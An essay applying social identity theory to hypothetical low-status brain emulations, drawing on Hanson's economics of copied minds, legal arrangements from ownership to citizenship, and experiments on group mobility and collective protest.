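# How low-status emulated minds would respond to their position: individual mobility, social creativity or social competition

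## Emulated minds, their possible legal positions and three responses to low status

Social identity theory describes how people respond when they belong to a group that others look down on. According to the theory, they try to leave the group, find a standard by which it looks better, or challenge the group above. Their choice depends largely on whether they believe that a person can leave the group, that the ranking is deserved, and that it could change. Psychologists developed the theory with classes, nations and ethnic groups in mind, but it can also help us think about how computer copies of human minds would behave if they lived and worked under biological humans who ranked them lower. No published study appears to have applied the theory to such minds, so any prediction about them is an inference from research on people. The prediction also depends on law and economics, because a mind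 that somebody owns is in a very different position from one that merely lacks a vote, even if humans look down on both equally.

### Emulations and the state of the technology

An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The original is the biological person whose brain was scanned to make the emulation.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sharply distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report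 that it did not. The distinction matters here because a program that only talks like a resentful employee gives little reason to expect human motives, whereas a working emulation would have whatever produces resentment in the original.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody is close. Emulating one requires recording the activity of its neurons, mapping the connections between them, and running a model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no team had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The nearest attempts covered about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a millimetre-long worm, *C. elegans*. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000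 identified cells.

Progress since then has mostly been with flies. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fruit-fly neurons connected to a simulated body, which walks towards food, grooms itself and eats. The company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that separately trained controllers move the legs. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest complete brain map to date, that of a male fruit fly. It contains over 166,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

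Estimates of the time remaining are rough. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years off and a human emulation "a few decades away". According to a 2026 review summarised in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, mapping every connection in a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people. Such imaging does not pick out single neurons, and the result would be a simulation in the sense above, although news about "digital twins" of the brain can make human emulation seem closer.

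### How emulations could do most of the work and still rank low

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of an economy with emulations, which he calls "ems". In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations are cheap to make and easy to copy, then applies standard results from economics and other fields to work out what would follow.

Hanson's argument depends mainly on copying. An employer who can train one worker and then copy it a million times never runs short of workers, so competition drives pay down towards the cost of keeping a worker running. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities once about 1,000 people have supplied scans that compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks. Emulations then do nearly every job, working perhaps twelve hours of each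 day as they experience it. Biological humans cannot earn wages, but they live comfortably on what they already own, rather like retired people today. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, although their total wealth grows fast.

So a group can be indispensable to production and have very little, but it doesn't necessarily have low status. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner's 1979 chapter and the founding statement of social identity theory, uses "status" to mean "a ranking or hierarchy of perceived prestige". It treats status as the outcome of a comparison between groups, not as a resource like wealth or power. The three often go together, but they need not. Emulations who could stop the economy by stopping work would have a kind of power even if humans regarded them as equipment, and a rich emulation might still find that no human wanted it as a neighbour.

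Hanson does not predict that emulations would have low status. In his scenario, most emulations think it good to be an emulation. Faster minds carry many of the marks of high status, and the typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human. If any group is looked down on in that world, it is humans, who receive gratitude from emulations "but not respect".

The low status of emulations is therefore an assumption. It fits best with an earlier or more regulated period, in which humans still write the laws, own most of the hardware and decide whom to honour. The assumption must also include emulations sharing the low opinion that others have of them, because Tajfel and Turner are mainly concerned with rankings that the lower group itself has absorbed. Emulations who privately thought humans slow and quaint would have plenty to complain of, but they would feel little or none of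 the particular discomfort that the theory describes. Whether emulations accept their low rank is therefore the first thing to check before using the theory.

### What the theory says

Decades of research had often found that members of subordinate groups, including Black Americans, French Canadians and Māori, tended to run down their own group and admire the dominant one. This contradicted the leading theory of the time, which Tajfel and Turner call realistic group conflict theory and credit to the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his associates. It held that groups become hostile when their interests really conflict, which implies that the people at the bottom of an unequal society should be the most hostile to those at the top. The pattern then changed within about ten years, as members of these same groups began to reject the low opinion of themselves, often with a new political militancy.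 New deprivation could not explain the change, because their material deprivation had in many cases lessened by then. Tajfel and Turner looked for the explanation in how the groups saw themselves.

Part of their evidence came from minimal group experiments, in which Tajfel and his colleagues divided people into two groups on a trivial pretext. The participants did not interact and did not know who else was in their group. Each then divided money between pairs of other participants, identified only by a code number and a group label. People favoured their own group, and they tended to give it less money than they could have if that put it further ahead of the other group. The favouritism persisted even when the experimenters told participants that the division was random. Fairness also influenced the choices, so the favouritism was only a tendency. If emulations keep human psychology, the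 division into "emulation" and "human" might be enough by itself to start favouritism on both sides, before any dispute about wages or rights.

In the resulting theory, people want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image, which Tajfel and Turner call social identity, comes from the groups they belong to. Members judge a group's value only by comparing it with particular other groups on qualities they care about. When the comparison goes badly, they will try either to move to a better-regarded group or to improve the standing of their own.

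A bad comparison with another group troubles only people who identify with their own group, meaning that they have made it part of who they are. The groups must also differ in a quality that carries some value in their society, and the other group must seem worth comparing with. Being labelled by outsiders is not enough to make people identify with a group, although Tajfel and Turner think that outsiders' definitions can, over time, become a powerful cause of how a group defines itself. This suggests that a law putting all emulations in a single legal category could eventually lead them to see themselves as a group, even those who at first thought of themselves simply as their originals.

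#### Two sets of beliefs

How people respond to low status depends first on which of two broad beliefs they lean towards, which Tajfel and Turner call "social mobility" and "social change". Sociologists use "social mobility" to mean the proportion of people who actually move from one class to another. Tajfel and Turner expressly reject that meaning and use the term for the belief that society is flexible and permeable, so that a dissatisfied person can move up through talent, hard work or luck. This belief, rather than the actual rate of movement, is what matters for predicting behaviour, and it can be common where few people move or rare where a fair number do.

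"Social change" is the opposite belief, that the divisions are so marked that nobody can escape a low position alone. A caste system is the obvious example, but Tajfel and Turner also mention the millions who were out of work in the 1930s. No rule kept those people in their position, but escaping it by individual effort looked impossible. The closer a group comes to this belief, the more uniformly its members behave towards the other group, and the more they treat that group's members as interchangeable.

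#### Three strategies

A person who leans towards the first belief will tend to choose individual mobility, which means leaving the low-status group or at least keeping a distance from it. This may solve the problem for that person, but it does not improve the group's status, and it weakens the group somewhat because people who are trying to leave do not readily organise with those who remain.

In social creativity, members stay in the group but change how they compare it with others. They can look for a new quality to compare. In a study by Lemaine that Tajfel and Turner cite, groups of children competed at building huts, and those given worse materials turned their attention to the hut's surroundings. Members can also keep the same quality and reverse its value, as the slogan "Black is beautiful" did, or compare themselves with a group that is even worse off. These strategies need not change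 who has the housing and the jobs, and Tajfel and Turner suspect they have a drawback, since the group may hide its real deprivation from itself or take up a pointless rivalry with another deprived group.

In social competition, members of the low-status group act together to equalise or reverse the two groups' positions. When the groups differ in money, land or office, this means open conflict over them.

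#### Three perceptions

Three perceptions largely determine which strategy people adopt. Permeability is how possible members of the lower group believe it is for an individual to move into the higher one. Legitimacy is how far people think the ranking is deserved and was fairly reached, and stability is how fixed they think it is.

Tajfel and Turner expect many people to try individual mobility where the boundary between groups seems permeable. Where it seems closed, members are left with the two group strategies, social creativity and social competition, and which they take depends on whether they can imagine the ranking coming out differently. Tajfel and Turner call a conceivable different outcome a cognitive alternative. Their example is two football teams that finish first and second. Nobody disputes which team did better, but the order could change next season, so the teams keep comparing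 themselves with each other. When a ranking seems part of the natural order, people low in it may stop comparing themselves with those above, and the society can be quiet despite its inequality. That quiet ends soonest when people come to see the ranking as both undeserved and changeable, provided that they cannot, or do not want to, leave their group as individuals.

Tajfel and Turner expect that a dominant group that thinks it deserves its position will respond to any challenge with intense discrimination. They suggest as an example the American South after the Civil War, where white people who had called the enslaved population childlike soon turned to openly hostile stereotypes. Humans who had been fond of their emulations might change in the same way, though this too is only an inference.

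Tajfel and Turner say that the main causes of social conflict lie in economic, political and historical structures, and that their psychological theory is a supplement. An emulation whose owner can hurt it has ordinary reasons to resist that have nothing to do with prestige. The theory can help explain what form the resistance takes and why there is sometimes so little of it.

### Six legal and economic arrangements

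Hanson also supplies a useful way to describe degrees of unfreedom. He set it out in a dispute with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that emulations would all be docile slaves. As Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, points out, control over a person's pain, control over their actions and control over their income are separate property rights. Owners in the past have combined them in different ways, and he distinguishes four packages:

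- *Full control.* The owner holds all three rights and uses pain, or the threat of it, to force specific tasks. Galley rowing, silver mining and cotton picking are his examples.
- *Mixed control.* The worker decides many details of the job, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or gains some standing. Owners used this more for domestic slaves, for complex work, and for people with good opportunities for sabotage or escape.
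- *Debt.* The worker owes a loan but mostly chooses the job, the location and the living arrangements.
- *Ransom.* The owner sells the rights back to the worker, or to the worker's associates, and often takes a debt in exchange.

The first three arrangements below come from these packages. The other three are positions a legal system might give to emulations nobody owns. Hanson's packages deal with pain, actions and income, so the entries on copying, deletion and the vote are stipulations chosen to keep the cases distinct.

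| Arrangement | Who decides the work | Who gets the income | Who decides on copying and deletion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owned emulations | Owner | Owner | Owner | No |
| 2. Self-purchase | Owner sets the job; emulation decides many details | Owner, apart from a share that the emulation keeps | Owner, until the emulation buys its freedom | No |
| 3. Debt | Emulation | Emulation, after repayments | Emulation, unless it defaults | No |
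| 4. Selective admission | Admitted few: themselves. The rest: as before | Admitted few: themselves. The rest: as before | Admitted few: themselves. The rest: as before | Admitted few only |
| 5. Free workers without a vote | Emulation | Emulation | Emulation, under laws made by humans | No |
| 6. Equal citizenship | Emulation | Emulation | Emulation, under laws made by both | Yes |

The owner of an emulation has full control over it, with powers that no slaveholder ever had, such as pausing the mind, deleting it, or restoring a copy saved before it became difficult. Hanson doubts that such ownership would be common, because most jobs in his scenario are complex and depend on motivation, which slavery damages, and because wages are so close to running costs that an owner could take little. But he concedes that some jobs would suit full control, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies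 of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector. Slavery might therefore involve a very large number of minds copied from very few originals.

Under self-purchase, the emulation can save its share of the income and pay a ransom. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan and expects clans to act as units of finance and legal liability, so a clan could plausibly pool its money to buy out its members. An emulation that buys itself on credit moves into the debt arrangement.

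An emulation in debt must repay the cost of its creation and its hardware, and the time this takes depends on how far its wage exceeds its running costs. Leaving interest aside, an initial debt *D* takes *D*/(*w* − *h*) years to clear, where *w* is the yearly wage and *h* is the yearly running cost. If *D* equals ten years of running costs, an emulation that earns four times its running costs clears the debt in a little over three years. One that earns 1.1 times its running costs needs a hundred years, and with interest it may never finish. Both wages fall within the range that Hanson predicts. He thinks debt is close enough to ordinary free choice not to be strongly objectionable, at least when people enter it freely. He also notes that most slavery today is debt bondage. Both views can be right, because the same contract can bind one emulation for a few years and another for life.

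In selective admission, a human authority grants full citizenship to a few emulations for their wealth, service or exceptional skill and leaves the status of the others unchanged. A government could add this policy to any of the economic systems that deny emulations a vote.

Free workers without a vote can own property, make contracts, change jobs and refuse to let anyone copy them. Economically they are close to most of the emulations in Hanson's book, but humans still decide the taxes, the price rules for hardware and the law on copying. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so one that cannot pay its bills can slow down, whereas a human would go hungry. It stays free and alive, but the world seems to move faster around it.

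Equal citizenship gives emulations the same civil and political rights as humans, whatever they earn, but it does not guarantee equal status. Their wages could remain near subsistence and humans could still consider them inferior, just as groups with full legal equality today may have low prestige.

Some existing law would already obstruct the more generous arrangements. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars courts and legislatures in the state from recognising personhood in artificial intelligence or inanimate objects, and the Utah Code (2026) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, so an emulation would probably be denied personhood there. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would make it harder to argue that an emulation is not AI, since it defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of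 simulating humanlike cognitive functions".

### Copying and the vote

Equal citizenship raises a problem that no earlier extension of the vote has faced, because anyone with spare hardware can make more voters. A copy has the same memories and mental habits as its original and will presumably vote the same way, at least at first. In a country with a million human voters, an emulation that made a million and one copies of itself could win every election. It is also far from clear whether a copy that begins on the morning of an election and ends by the close of the working day should have a vote. Hanson expects such one-day copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most work.

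Hanson concludes that "one em one vote works badly". He thinks that weighting votes by speed is feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring. Weighting would stop owners from gaining votes by splitting their hardware among more copies. Suppose that somebody owns enough hardware to run minds at a combined speed of *H* times the human rate, and divides it equally among *n* copies, each running at speed *H*/*n*. With one vote each, the owner controls *n* votes and can get more by increasing *n*. With votes weighted by speed, the total is *n* × *H*/*n*, which is *H* however many copies there are. Owners could still gain votes by buying more hardware, so those with more money could get more votes. A human, at speed one, would also have a thousandth of the vote of a typical emulation in Hanson's scenario, which human voters are unlikely to accept.

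Another possibility is to give one vote to each person who was ever born, shared among all of that person's copies and the biological original, if he or she survived the scan. Copying then could not increase the number of votes, so emulations could not outvote humans by multiplying. But emulations would have almost no voting power. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, so the bulk of the emulated workforce would share about 1,000 votes. A worker with a million living copies would have a millionth of a vote. The copies would also have to agree on how to cast or split their vote after living different lives.

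Because copying emulations would also multiply their votes, humans who wanted to keep them from voting would have an argument that does not depend on contempt for them, and some emulations might find it persuasive. A government could avoid the problem by limiting copying, and one vote for each emulation would then work much as it does for people. Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and surveillance, because any place that allowed copying could produce workers, and voters, more cheaply than the rest.

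## Judging whether an individual emulation can move up

People try individual mobility when the boundary above them seems permeable. People have often risen in societies that ranked them by something they could not change, so an emulation might also rise even though it cannot become a biological human.

Armenta, Stroebe and colleagues (2017), in *Permeability of group boundaries*, distinguish two meanings of permeability that earlier research had conflated. Membership permeability is the possibility of changing groups, as when a player moves to another sports team, while status permeability is the possibility of gaining higher social status. Emulations cannot become biological humans, but they could have a good deal of status permeability.

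### Ways up for a mind that cannot become biological

The obvious way for an owned emulation to move up is to buy its freedom. Freedom is a very large gain, but the freed emulation is still an emulation. Citizenship may go further, because it makes the emulation a member of a group that includes humans. Humans who rank people by citizenship, and don't much care what they are made of, would have to count the new citizen as one of their own.

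An emulation could also rent a robot body and go where humans go for as long as it could pay the rent. A fast emulation would have to slow down to about human speed to hold a conversation. A job in a human institution, such as a law firm or a university, would give an emulation rank in an organisation that humans already respect, but the humans there decide whom to admit.

An emulation can try to pass as human online without anyone's permission. If it succeeds, humans will believe it is one of them, at least until somebody finds out. Passing also gives it a reason to avoid other emulations, who might expose it. In *Prejudice*, a textbook on the psychology of relations between groups, Brown (2011) notes that extreme forms of passing among people can cause many difficulties.

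Whether an individual emulation can move up depends on which group humans look down on. If they look down on owned minds, much as employers once looked down on servants, an emulation that buys its freedom leaves the low-status group. If they look down on all emulations, it only gets a better position within that group and still cannot leave it. The best evidence would be how humans treat emulations that have already succeeded. If humans still refuse to work under a free, rich and well-qualified emulation, other emulations will probably notice and may stop seeing freedom as a way out of low status.

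### Rules, rates and beliefs

Suppose the law lets any owned emulation buy its freedom, one in ten thousand does so each year, and most owned emulations believe they have about one chance in ten. Their response depends on the chance they believe they have, so someone who looked only at the law or the official statistics could be badly wrong about what they will do.

*Explaining inequality tolerance in the lab* (Lois and Petkanopoulou, 2023) cites research that finds high hopes of rising alongside low actual mobility mainly in the United States and not in other countries. It also cites survey data in which people whose own position had stagnated or worsened lowered their expectations. One explanation it discusses for the gap between hopes and mobility is that societies which see themselves as meritocratic publicise personal success stories and blame the poor for being incompetent, which hides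 how closed the boundaries between groups are. An owner who wanted emulations to stay hopeful could do the same by publicising the few that bought their freedom and telling the rest to work harder.

An emulation's speed can also make its beliefs about its chances differ from the actual rate. A law that frees 1% of owned emulations each calendar year might look fairly generous to the humans who wrote it. If that rate stays constant, the average wait is about 100 calendar years, or 100,000 years of experience for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. The same emulation would wait 1,500 subjective years for a citizenship application that takes officials eighteen months to process. An emulation that controlled its own speed could pause until the answer came, but an owned one would need an owner willing to do without its work. Asking emulations about their chances over a period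 of their own experience, such as the next twenty subjective years, is therefore better than asking about their chances by a calendar date.

### Why exit might weaken joint action

Tajfel and Turner illustrate the belief in mobility by quoting the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that Americans had long thought of success as a kind of exit. In Hirschman's description, the person who rises leaves the old group for the next one up and "takes his immediate family along, but hardly anyone else".

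Tajfel and Turner think exit makes a group harder to organise, because members who hope to leave identify less with it and see less clearly that it has interests of its own. They suggest that the resulting low morale can, in the long run, hinder any improvement in the group's status.

An emulation's "immediate family" might be enormous. If the copies of one original pooled their money and bought themselves out together, a million workers could leave at once without abandoning any of their own clan. But emulations from poorer clans would then have fewer allies, and might conclude that escape depended on belonging to the right clan.

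People who do well may stay interested in the group they came from. Brown mentions a finding from 1970 that many Black supporters of Black Power in the United States had middle or upper incomes. They were better off than other Black people but still saw that Black people as a group were worse off than white people. A freed emulation might similarly give money to a movement for emulation rights, which it could not have done while owned.

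### Experiments on open and closed groups

The claim that exit weakens solidarity holds only if an open boundary increases individual effort and reduces identification with the group, and this weaker identification makes joint action less likely. Some experiments address only some of these effects.

In an experiment published in 1990, the social psychologist Naomi Ellemers and her colleagues gave participants false feedback about their own ability and their group's status, and varied whether individuals could change groups and whether the group's status could change. Participants who could change groups tended to strive for individual mobility, whatever their group's status. They also identified less with their own group than participants who could not change groups, and some seemed to identify with the higher group before joining it.

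Two experiments that her group published in 1988 give a better idea of who becomes detached. Members of low-status groups identified less with their group when its boundary was permeable, and also when they received feedback that their own ability was high. In the experiment that separated the chance of moving up from the risk of moving down, members with high ability identified less with their group when they could move up than when they could not. If emulations respond the same way, the most skilled would be the first to lose interest in the rest, although they might have been the best organisers and the hardest for humans to do without. This would happen to whole clans, since all the copies of a very able person start out equally able.

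Brown describes a later version, from 1993, set in an imaginary company. The experimenters told participants that one group would be managers and the other workers, and then made everybody a worker. Some participants believed that an exceptional individual performance could get them into management. Those who saw no such chance identified more strongly with the other workers. How fair and stable the arrangement seemed also affected identification.

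Permeable boundaries do not always lower identification. In an experiment published in 1992, Ellemers and her colleagues expected them to do so in low-status groups that were also minorities, but the results did not confirm this. That matters for emulations, who would presumably be a small minority at first and could later outnumber humans many times over. More generally, according to *Testing the basic socio-structural assumptions of social identity theory*, a paper on women's leadership, there is solid evidence that identification is important, but scarce and mixed evidence that perceptions such as permeability determine people's strategies.

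#### A nearly closed group

In 1990, Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam tested the effect on joint action. As Brown describes the experiment, participants worked on a decision-making task, believing that a good performance might get them into a higher-status group. Members of that group would enter a lottery for $100, while everybody else would stay in one for $10. Afterwards the experimenters told them that the higher group had decided not to let anyone in yet.

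They also told participants how many people from the lower group might get in after later tests. Some heard that there was no limit, others that there was a quota of 30% or 2%, and the rest that the higher group would never admit anyone. Half the participants learned that they had only just missed getting in, and the other half that they had missed by a long way. Participants could accept the situation or protest collectively, for example by demanding a retest for the whole group or writing a joint letter of complaint.

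Participants facing a completely closed group favoured collective protest most. Those facing the 2% quota showed relatively little interest in it, although their chances were nearly as bad, so protest may not grow steadily as the odds get worse. Psychologists call such a quota tokenism, because the higher group admits a very few members of the lower one and excludes the rest.

The smallest quota in the experiment is 2%, so the result may not hold for a government that tries to keep emulations quiet by admitting only a handful. If only one emulation in a million were admitted, people might well regard that as no chance at all.

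Brown writes that the participants who had narrowly missed getting in showed the most collective protest, but according to the experimenters' own abstract, these participants favoured individual protest. In both accounts, participants who had been far from getting in were more inclined to accept their position. If an owner raised the price of freedom, emulations that had almost saved enough to buy it would probably be angrier than those that had never come close, but it is uncertain whether they would organise.

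### An experiment with three costly choices

Earlier studies mostly asked people what they would do or how they felt. Lois and Petkanopoulou had participants pay for their choices, and also let them choose neither individual effort nor joint action. Without that option, people who have given up on joint action can only choose individual effort, which makes the two look more opposed than they are.

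Their first experiment involved 232 people in the United Kingdom, who played online in groups of four. Each participant earned a place by counting zeros in tables of numbers. The experimenters then said that they would assign people at random to a low income of £1 or a high income of £5, but in fact gave all four players the low income. In each of ten rounds, a player had ten points to divide among three uses:

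- *Collective action.* Points went into a public pool. If the four players' total passed one threshold, incomes became £2 for the low group and £4 for the high group. If it passed a higher threshold, everyone got £3.
- *Individual mobility.* Points went into a personal account. If the round turned out to be a "mobility round", the two players with the most points in their accounts received the high income for that round.
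- *Inaction.* Each point could be exchanged for five pence, with no risk.

The experimenters varied the thresholds, so that joint action was easier for some groups than for others. They also varied how likely rising seemed, by telling some players that earlier participants had put the probability of a mobility round at 10% and telling others 50%. None of the rounds in this first experiment was a mobility round. Players who failed to rise heard only that either the round had not been a mobility round or they had put in too few points.

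The difference between 10% and 50% might matter to a player because it can change which choice earns more money. For a rough calculation, suppose all four players put everything into their personal accounts, so each has an even chance of being one of the two who rise, and rising is worth an extra £4. At 50%, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × £4 = £1, twice the 50 pence from cashing in ten points. At 10%, it is only 20 pence, so a player who cares only about money should take the cash.

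Players with good prospects put more into their personal accounts throughout all ten rounds, even though nobody ever rose. But Lois and Petkanopoulou found no significant effect of prospects on collective action. The difficulty of joint action, and with it the belief that joint action could succeed, clearly mattered much more. Whether the thresholds were high or low, players began by putting about half their points into the pool. By the last round, this had dropped to 17% with high thresholds but was still about 50% with low ones.

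The second experiment, with 664 people, allowed some real mobility. In every group, two players rose in the first round. In some groups nobody rose again, while in others two players also rose in four of the nine later rounds. This time the experimenters told players when nobody had moved up. Frequent mobility increased individual effort over time, mostly because players put in points they would otherwise have cashed. It had no detectable effect on collective action.

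These results are evidence against the claim that open boundaries weaken joint action, but they don't refute it. Lois and Petkanopoulou sized the first experiment to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small one. Players with good prospects put more points into their personal accounts, and about 40% of that increase in the first experiment and 48% in the second came from the public pool. That would fit a modest loss to collective action that was too small to distinguish from chance. Players overwhelmingly thought the income gap unfair, and Lois and Petkanopoulou suggest that prospects of rising might matter more where people accept the inequality.

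These experiments are also limited because nobody left the low-income group for good. A player who rose was back in the group at the start of the next round, with ten new points and the same reasons to want a fairer division. The damage that Tajfel and Turner describe comes from people who detach themselves from the group and perhaps never return. An emulation that permanently became a citizen would be a better test of that than a player who was rich for one round.

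The experiments also had no condition in which players learned that the higher group was permanently closed, the condition in which Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam found the most collective protest. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible. Admitting even a few people to a closed group might reduce protest considerably, while admitting more might have little further effect. If this carries over to emulations, a small initial scheme for admitting them would prevent more protest than expanding it later.

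#### How hope survives failure

Explicit feedback changed how long players kept trying. In the second experiment, players with good prospects put slightly more into their personal accounts over the first four rounds, but gradually gave up as they were repeatedly told that nobody had risen. In the first experiment, such players carried on when they could not tell whether the boundary was closed or they had done too little. Their stated belief that the boundary was permeable also fell, but their effort did not. Continued effort would therefore not be reliable evidence that emulations still had much hope.

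Players also differed a great deal in how they behaved over the ten rounds, and Lois and Petkanopoulou sorted them into three types. In the first experiment, 47% mainly pursued individual mobility throughout, 42% kept contributing to the pool, and 11% gradually switched to taking the cash. In the second, which gave explicit feedback, the shares were 37%, 31% and 33%. Neither good prospects nor frequent mobility changed how common each type was. A forecast for emulations should therefore give the proportion of each type where it can. But if most emulations are copies of about 1,000 people, those proportions will depend heavily on which people were copied.

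### What freedom might cost

Under self-purchase, how permeable the boundary seems depends partly on how long an emulation must save. A hypothetical emulation earns 105 per subjective year, costs 100 per subjective year to run, and has an owner who will free it for 200. If it keeps the whole surplus, it saves 5 a year and needs 40 subjective years, or about 15 calendar days at a thousand times human speed.

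In those two weeks the emulation has saved for about as long as a human working life, though a human official might think the wait very reasonable. If its earnings fall by less than 5%, to 100.5, the surplus is only 0.5 and saving takes ten times as long, which is 400 subjective years or about five calendar months.

The time an emulation needs to buy its freedom follows the formula for clearing a debt, with the price of freedom *P* in place of the debt. An emulation that keeps only a share *k* of its surplus must save for *P*/(*k*(*w* − *h*)) subjective years. If the owner leaves it one fifth of the surplus, the 40 years become 200. The owner may also control *P*, and could raise it whenever the emulation comes close to saving enough. Whether emulations believe they can buy their freedom will therefore depend a good deal on whether they trust the owner, or a court, to keep the price steady.

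#### Why the price could fall almost to zero

A price of 200 makes sense if the owner loses a worker who is hard to replace. But an owner with a saved copy can start it on the same hardware as soon as the freed emulation has gone, and so loses little more than the cost of making the copy. If that loss is 0.1, the owner would profit at any higher price, and an emulation with a surplus of 5 could save 0.1 in about a week of its own time. Even with a surplus of 0.5, it would need only about ten weeks.

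Competition between owners might not bring the price of freedom down that far. If one owner holds the only scan of a particularly good engineer, a freed copy becomes a rival supplier of the same skill and could make more copies of itself. The owner would want payment for that risk, or a promise not to copy. An owner might also keep the price high because emulations work harder when they hope to earn their freedom, and they would lose that incentive if freedom were given away.

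A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* argues that owning emulations might hardly be worthwhile. If chips and electricity cost far more than copying, an owned emulation's work costs almost as much as a free one's. A slight customer preference for free labour, or a minor legal obstacle to slavery, could then make free labour the better choice. The commenter adds that an emulation earning 0.1% above subsistence leaves its owner almost nothing to spend on watching and punishing it. The argument depends on thin margins, so it is weaker for emulations with rare skills, which could earn their owners a good deal of money.

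Hardware would then be the real barrier. The freed emulation has to leave the owner's machine and pay for another, so it still has running costs of 100 a year. If its earnings of 105 fall by 5%, they no longer cover those costs, and it must slow down or borrow. If it wants to own its hardware, and the price is 1,000, or ten years of running costs, it must save for 200 subjective years with earnings of 105, and for 2,000 with earnings of 100.5.

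If the law allowed self-purchase and a large proportion of emulations achieved it, the boundary between owned and free emulations would look highly permeable by any official measure, even if freed emulations did the same work as before for nearly the same income. Emulations who saw this might stop regarding freedom as moving up and start to think of hardware owners as the group above them. Predicting their behaviour would then require estimating how likely they thought they were to become hardware owners.

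### When one copy moves up

Suppose an employer runs a million copies of one worker and promotes one of them to a management job that comes with citizenship. Whether the other copies count this as mobility depends on how they see the promoted copy. If each copy thinks of all the copies as itself, it may feel that it has risen. If it thinks of the others as relatives, it may be proud but still want a promotion of its own. It may also see the promoted copy as just another worker who got the job. Research on people cannot settle this, because no person has ever been copied, so researchers would have to ask the copies themselves.

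The second experiment by Lois and Petkanopoulou suggests that the promotion could keep the others trying. Two of the four players rose in each mobility round while the other two watched. Afterwards both pairs divided their points in similar ways, so seeing somebody else rise had about the same effect as rising. The players who watched were strangers to those who rose. A copy that sees its double promoted might be even more encouraged, because it could hardly have better evidence that somebody like itself can do the job.

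But that evidence also makes it harder for a copy to blame itself for failing. People in the experiments kept trying for longest when they could believe they had not done enough. A copy that was identical to the successful one until yesterday knows that it did not fail for lack of ability, and it may conclude that it failed because there was one job and a million candidates. It has also missed promotion as narrowly as anyone could. In Brown's account of the tokenism experiment, people in that position protested collectively the most.

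Brown also describes a 1940s study of the American army, which found more dissatisfaction in the air force, where the prospects of promotion were good, than in the military police, where they were poor. The proposed explanation was that airmen felt worse off because they could compare themselves with colleagues who had been promoted. An identical copy in a better job would be an unusually close comparison. Promoting one copy out of a million therefore seems more likely to annoy the rest than to satisfy them, unless they identify very strongly with the clan. This is a guess based on several findings about people, none of which involved anything like a copy.

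Copying can also make mobility statistics misleading. Suppose an owner has a million copies and frees one, which then makes 999,999 free copies of itself. Slightly more than half of the clan is then free, with a million free members and 999,999 owned ones, but only one of the million originally owned copies has been freed. To measure mobility, a statistician would have to follow particular emulations over time and leave out any that were created free. An owner could even raise the free share of the clan to 100% by freeing one copy and deleting the rest.

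The promoted copy would have problems too. *Ingroup and Outgroup Support for Upward Mobility*, a study of low-status groups such as ethnic minorities, describes a dilemma for people who rise. The higher group may reject them if they keep their ties to the old group, and the old group may reject them if they don't. In laboratory research, people who got into a higher group under a token quota did recognise the injustice to their old group as a whole. A promoted copy would presumably recognise it too, since it remembers doing the same work as the others and knows that any of them could have had its place. It might use its position to help them. But if it runs at a thousand times human speed, it could spend a thousand subjective years as a citizen in one calendar year, and its loyalties might change a good deal in that time.

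## Judging whether the ranking looks fair and open to change

An emulation that cannot rise alone, or does not want to leave the others behind, still shares its group's low rank. Whether it accepts that rank depends largely on legitimacy (whether humans seem to deserve their higher place) and stability (whether they seem sure to keep it). An emulation might think humans have no right to rule but expect them to continue, or think they earned their place but expect them to fall behind soon. The two judgments are easy to confuse because people who think a ranking is unjust often hope it will fall.

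### Secure and insecure comparisons

In Tajfel and Turner's terms, the comparison between their two football teams is insecure because the order could change next season. A comparison is secure when nobody can conceive of a different result. Any emulation could picture a country that honours emulations above humans, but this would count as a cognitive alternative, and make the comparison with humans insecure, only if the emulation thought that events could actually lead there.

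Tajfel and Turner argue that people who cannot or will not leave their group reject low status fastest when the ranking seems both undeserved and changeable, because these doubts give them new grounds for comparing the groups. An emulation that took human superiority for granted might never ask whether its human manager was good at the job. It might start asking after a broken promise or a surprising court ruling.

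Groups at the top can feel insecure too, either because the group below is starting to challenge them or because their own values conflict with the basis of their position. Humans who believed in equal treatment for all minds but lived on the earnings of minds they owned would feel insecure for the second reason. Tajfel and Turner tentatively suggest that a group which doubts its right to a higher position discriminates more while that position is secure and less once it becomes unstable.

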